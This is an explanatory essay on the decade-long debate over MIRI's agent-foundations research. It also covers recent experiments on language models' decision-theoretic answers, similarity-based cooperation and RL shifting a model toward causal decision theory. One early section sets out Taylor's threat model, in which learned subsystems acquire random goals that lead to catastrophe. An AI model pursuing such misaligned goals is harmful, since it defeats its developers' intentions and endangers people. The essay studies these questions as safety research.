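Researchers have disagreed for about a decade over whether learned systems need an explicit theory of good reasoning. AI developers mostly train large neural networks to predict text and to earn rewards for finishing tasks, without scoring them against logical induction or an infra-Bayesian worst case. The resulting models can still prove theorems and explain Newcomb's problem. Much of the dispute concerns MIRI's work on decision theory, logical uncertainty and related problems, known in the field as highly reliable agent design (HRAD).

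### Reasoning that designers understand

In 2017, Jessica Taylor, who had worked on these problems at MIRI, reconstructed the case for the research. She distinguished top-level reasoning, which a system does in a way its designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which the top-level process produces and the designers by default don't understand. In the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the tree search, self-play and gradient descent are top-level reasoning, while whatever happens inside the trained network that proposes moves is subsystem reasoning.

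Training a network to predict mathematics moves the problem of logical uncertainty into the network without anyone having solved it. Suppose the network assigns 30.1 percent to each statement in the Benford test. The designers know that gradient descent reduced the loss, but they don't know whether the network's answer depends on the numbers being powers of 3 or would be the same for any enormous number. If it would be the same for any enormous number, the network would fail badly on powers of 10, which always begin with a 1.

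Taylor's argument is about consequentialist reasoning, or choosing actions, including plans that take months or years, by predicting their results. Taylor also uses the term "pivotal act" to mean, roughly, an action big enough to decide how the arrival of advanced AI turns out.

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. Ordinary AI development won't produce good consequentialist reasoning at the top level.
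3. In the first such systems, this reasoning will therefore happen only in subsystems.
4. Subsystem reasoning of this kind will come with a more or less random goal, which won't match human interests.
5. Ordinary AI development will therefore produce powerful systems with the wrong goals, causing a catastrophe.

One of her examples for step 4 is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that treats every program as a hypothesis about its data and favours short programs that predict well. She argued that, with enough computation, the best predictors would eventually be programs containing reasoners with their own goals. A person could understand the induction rule perfectly without knowing anything about those reasoners. Taylor added that understanding a system's reasoning wouldn't be enough, because someone would still have to direct the system at the right objective.

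Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, denied that people must understand good reasoning before they can build a highly capable system. He would worry less if they had to, because nobody could then build such a system without the understanding that might make it safe. He thought that good consequentialist reasoning has a short description, and that people who know it will be better able to design systems that reason in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". A very capable system built without any theory is therefore not evidence against his position.

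Other readers questioned particular steps. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted her reconstruction, was most sceptical of the first step. He thought the earliest systems able to perform pivotal acts might reason about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo does with board moves. Another reader agreed that learned subsystems would become smarter than the parts people understand, but expected them to be a "pile of hacks" with no simple, complete description. This is a serious objection to Soares, because a short description of good reasoning would then not describe the system developers had.

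### Making whatever works safe

Paul Christiano took a different approach. Safety researchers are a small part of the field, so he didn't expect them to invent a better way of building AI. In Taylor's summary of his views, they should take whatever technique makes systems capable and look for an equally powerful version that does what people want. For example, if gradient descent makes a system competent, they should look for a way to use it to make the system safe as well. If that is impossible, a clear proof of why would help persuade developers that they need to coordinate.

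Christiano also thought that AI could help people with their more immediate goals before anyone settled on a decision theory. People may not have a decision theory, though they might arrive at one after long reflection. A helpful system would preserve the conditions for that reflection. Approval-directed agents, which act to earn an overseer's approval, fit this plan. He expected the details of good reasoning to be as messy as biology, and the success of deep learning supports this view to the extent that learned rules have worked better than handwritten ones.

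Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was more pessimistic than either side. He argued that philosophical views tend to diverge when people can't test them by experiment or proof, and that nobody knows how to specify a process of reflection that reliably reaches the right conclusions. He also expected a system serving complicated human values to be more expensive to design, maintain and secure than one with a simple goal. It might therefore lose out to less careful competitors.

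Dai also doubted that decision theory could wait. AI systems with different goals might soon have to bargain or merge, and a bad theory of bargaining could lose their owners a great deal. Christiano suggested that two equally powerful parties could pool their resources and later toss a coin for control. Dai answered that this would suit a party whose utility is linear in its resources, but not one whose utility is logarithmic. If there are 100 units to divide, and the winner of the toss gets 99 and the loser 1, the first party values the toss at 50 units, the same as an equal split, while the second values it at $\sqrt{99 \times 1}$, or about 10 units, and should refuse. Christiano replied that the alternative to the toss might be just as risky, and that bargaining was a separate problem that didn't look especially serious.

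### Tasks with and without cheap feedback

Taylor thought much of this disagreement depended on the distinction between learning problems and other tasks. She called a task a learning problem if people could score the system's output with less than about two weeks of work. Predicting whether a program will halt within an hour is a learning problem, and so is checking whether a formal proof is valid. Estimating the chance that a program will eventually halt, when it has already run for an hour, may not be a learning problem, because people may never find out whether it halts.

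Christiano's methods were designed mainly for learning problems. On other tasks, a system has to apply rules of reasoning it learned elsewhere. People evidently can do this, since astronomers make predictions about galaxies nobody can visit. A developer could search for agents that do well on small, checkable tasks and hope they generalise, but an agent might do well on those tasks for its own reasons and behave differently on the rest.

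According to Taylor, Christiano mostly agreed that simple rules of reasoning could generalise in this way and favoured theoretical work on finding them, though not MIRI's particular agenda.

### An estimate of 10 percent

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety research at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that HRAD had about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people to build safe advanced AI if it reached maturity and researchers did relatively little other safety work. He lowered the estimate to about 10 percent because he expected them to do other work.

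Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The best-known examples, Solomonoff induction and an idealised agent called AIXI, had mostly served as inspiration. He had also asked a small group of AI researchers to review five of MIRI's papers, and they thought the papers had little potential to reduce the risks. He thought systems could instead learn to reason from human examples and feedback, and could pick up rules of thumb that nobody had formalised. Such a system would presumably check with people before doing something unusual, so it could tolerate some mistakes in its theory.

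Soares replied that early design choices can cause trouble for decades. In the 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. He also thought a careful team without the relevant theory was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident. It would more probably fail to build advanced AI at all, or see that its system had the wrong goals but be unable to correct them in time.

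In the same discussion, Christiano pointed out that logical inductors and Solomonoff induction have reliability problems much like those of neural networks. He took this as a reason to work first on the problems the two approaches share. Dai objected that Christiano's approach might look more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find flaws in it.

Dewey still wanted some funding for HRAD. Few others would pay for it, and a 10 percent chance of significant help seemed worth having.

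### What the theory is supposed to do

The dispute was difficult partly because people defended the research for different reasons. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished four arguments for it in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*. The first is an argument only that the research is useful, while the other three are arguments that it is essential.

| Case | What the research would provide | Main objection |
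|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight into how AI systems might fail | It might also speed up dangerous progress |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency and reasoning, with or without an exact theory | Other research can clarify concepts too, and inexact ideas may be too weak to help |
| Precise specification | An exact theory from which people can build at least one system they understand | No such theory may exist, or it may be too costly to use |
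| Prediction | An exact theory that predicts roughly how any given system will behave | The same as for precise specification |

Designers who want a precise specification can choose the system that is easiest to understand, but a predictive theory has to work on whatever developers build. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism look like attempts at precise specification. Heuristic estimators are closer to prediction, because they are meant to estimate what a trained network will do, taking the network as it is.

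*Plausible cases for HRAD work*, the 2020 essay behind the paper, explains the objection that inexact ideas are too weak. A theory of ideal reasoning must first inform machine learning, which must then produce the advanced system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that inexact theories rarely remain useful after two such steps. One reply to the essay questioned the emphasis on exactness, arguing that a theory's usefulness depends on knowing how much accuracy it loses at each step. Another said that nobody should expect a fully predictive theory while advanced AI was still new.

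Rice and Manheim document how the main participants refined their positions but did not agree. Abram Demski wrote in 2018 that he didn't believe in one true decision theory, but that safety work seemed "fairly hopeless" while people remained so confused about agency. By 2020 he expected people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Dai had stopped working on decision theory, partly because he feared advancing AI capabilities, but in 2019 he still considered it useful for understanding how AI systems might fail. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, two of the three theorists who developed bounded inductive rationality, have since taken part in experiments on language models.

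### Language models on Newcomb-like problems

In 2024, Oesterheld and his co-authors released a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability, such as whether a model can tell what EDT or CDT recommends in a given situation, and have correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as what the model itself would do, and have no agreed answer. Random guessing gets 40 percent of the capability questions right.

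The early results no longer reflect what models can do. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent of the capability questions right. A model can therefore learn to apply rival decision theories correctly without being built according to any of them.

The original study also found that more capable models leaned more towards EDT. This could have been because all the models had the same leaning and the more capable ones expressed it more accurately. To test this, the researchers compared models that did equally well on the capability questions about a particular scenario, and found that overall capability still predicted their attitudes to that scenario.

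The trend has continued. In 2026, the benchmark's developers found a correlation of 0.97 between capability and rejecting CDT among Anthropic's models, and 0.55 among OpenAI's. But for Anthropic's main models, the attitude scores correlated just as closely with release date, so the cause could be anything else that changed steadily from one model to the next, including the amount of online discussion of decision theory in the training data.

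The measure is also open to question. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, suggests that better understanding leads models towards something that a choice between EDT and CDT doesn't quite capture. One candidate is functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that usually agrees with EDT in the dataset. After excluding questions with confounded wording, Cooper examined the 17 on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. FDT agreed with EDT on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can explain at most four of the departures.

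A model's stated view can also depend on the prompt. In the informal survey *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, all the major models said they would one-box. In another informal test, Anthropic's Fable took both boxes by default, but took one when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think.

### Choosing against a similar agent

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) looked at choices instead of opinions. They put nine language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent.

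Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Defecting is then better by 1 point whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it. Many of the models instead treated the similarity score $s$ as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. On those assumptions, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } s \cdot 1 + (1-s)\cdot(-1) = 2s - 1, \qquad \text{defect: } 0$$

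and a player should cooperate if the similarity is above 50 percent.

With the researchers' own payoffs, six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, chose more or less at random. These estimates are rough because each uses only ten samples.

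Some of the other results would worry a designer. Several models cooperated less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Three cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. Kundu and colleagues built a formal equilibrium theory that captures much of the models' reasoning, but nobody had trained the models to satisfy it, and they followed it only approximately.

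### Training that changes a model's decision theory

In 2024, Oesterheld and his co-authors asked whether reinforcement learning in Newcomb-like situations would make a language model favour CDT in general. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), which cites their question, reports that it did for one model, Kimi K2.6, in one artificial setting.

The researchers trained Kimi on 32 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs in the example above. At each step, the model gave 16 responses to a prompt. The training program graded each response by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced responses that did better than the group's average.

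If 8 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and gets a grade of $2 \times 7/15 - 1$, or about −0.07. Each defector meets 8 cooperators and gets $2 \times 8/15$, or about 1.07. The program therefore discourages cooperation, although the group would do better if everyone cooperated.

The usual policy gradient estimator is again missing a term. If the model and its copy each cooperate with probability $p$, the model's average payoff is $-p + 2p = p$, whose derivative is +1. The estimator holds the copy's behaviour fixed and so gives −1.

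Training on a handful of games also changed how Kimi answered abstract questions about decision theory. After 70 steps, it was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory in answer to an open question. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

Kimi's answers after training did not consistently reflect a change of theory. Before training, none of 20 sampled answers described cooperating with a copy as irrational, but afterwards 18 of 20 did. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour cooperating with a copy, recommends irrational behaviour in this game, Kimi never answered yes, before or after training. One reader suggested that the model simply associates CDT with defecting, so rewarding defection makes it favour CDT.

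*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* stresses that the researchers chose the setting to make the effect easy to find. The pressure may be much weaker in ordinary training with several agents, and developers may be able to cancel it by training directly for the attitudes they want. To do that, they would have to know which attitudes they want, a question Christiano had hoped to leave for later.

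### Mathematics without a theory of logical uncertainty

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledged that results without such proofs might contain errors. AI has also advanced the theory of robust agents, where GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound.

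Proving theorems requires judging which conjectures are plausible and which approaches are worth the time, before the answer is known. A model that does this well must handle logical uncertainty somehow. But the only known algorithm for logical induction is far too slow to use, and OpenAI didn't need a better one to build such a model. This is strong evidence that capable mathematical work doesn't require an explicit theory of logical uncertainty.

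It also fits steps 2 and 3 of Taylor's argument, because the judgement happens inside a trained network, where its designers can't easily inspect it. It doesn't contradict Soares, who never claimed the theory was necessary for capability.

Proofs are also an unusually favourable case. Because the Lean checker can verify them, finding proofs can be treated as a learning problem, and people can rely on a checked proof without trusting the model that found it. The checker can't assess a model's claim that an open conjecture is 90 percent likely to be true. A collection of finished manuscripts can't either, since it doesn't show how often the model was confident and wrong.

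Results are less impressive on tasks without a checker. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested models on biological hypotheses, giving them experimental evidence of varying relevance. The models could often tell which hypotheses were more likely, but the probabilities they stated were poorly calibrated in all three areas tested. The uncertainty was empirical rather than logical, so the result may not carry over to mathematics.

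Cooper and colleagues measured two other abilities that people would need to trust: judging philosophical and strategic arguments as human experts do, and being logically consistent, for example by never giving "A and B" a higher probability than "A". They had models generate nearly 14,000 consistency checks and included in their index the 567 they had verified themselves. On both tests, even the best models scored well below the estimated ceiling.

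The overall scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect the argument test to start saturating in about a year. The rise supports Christiano's hope that learned reasoning will extend to tasks where feedback is hard to get. But the test measures agreement with human experts, so it can't show whether a model's judgement is still sound where the experts are wrong or have no view. Training for consistency wouldn't settle this either, because a model can be consistent and wrong.

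A developer would learn more from a model's record of forecasts on conjectures that people later settled, and a good record would justify some trust in its forecasts for similar conjectures. To extend that trust to questions nobody will settle, the developer would still need some account of how the model arrives at its answers.
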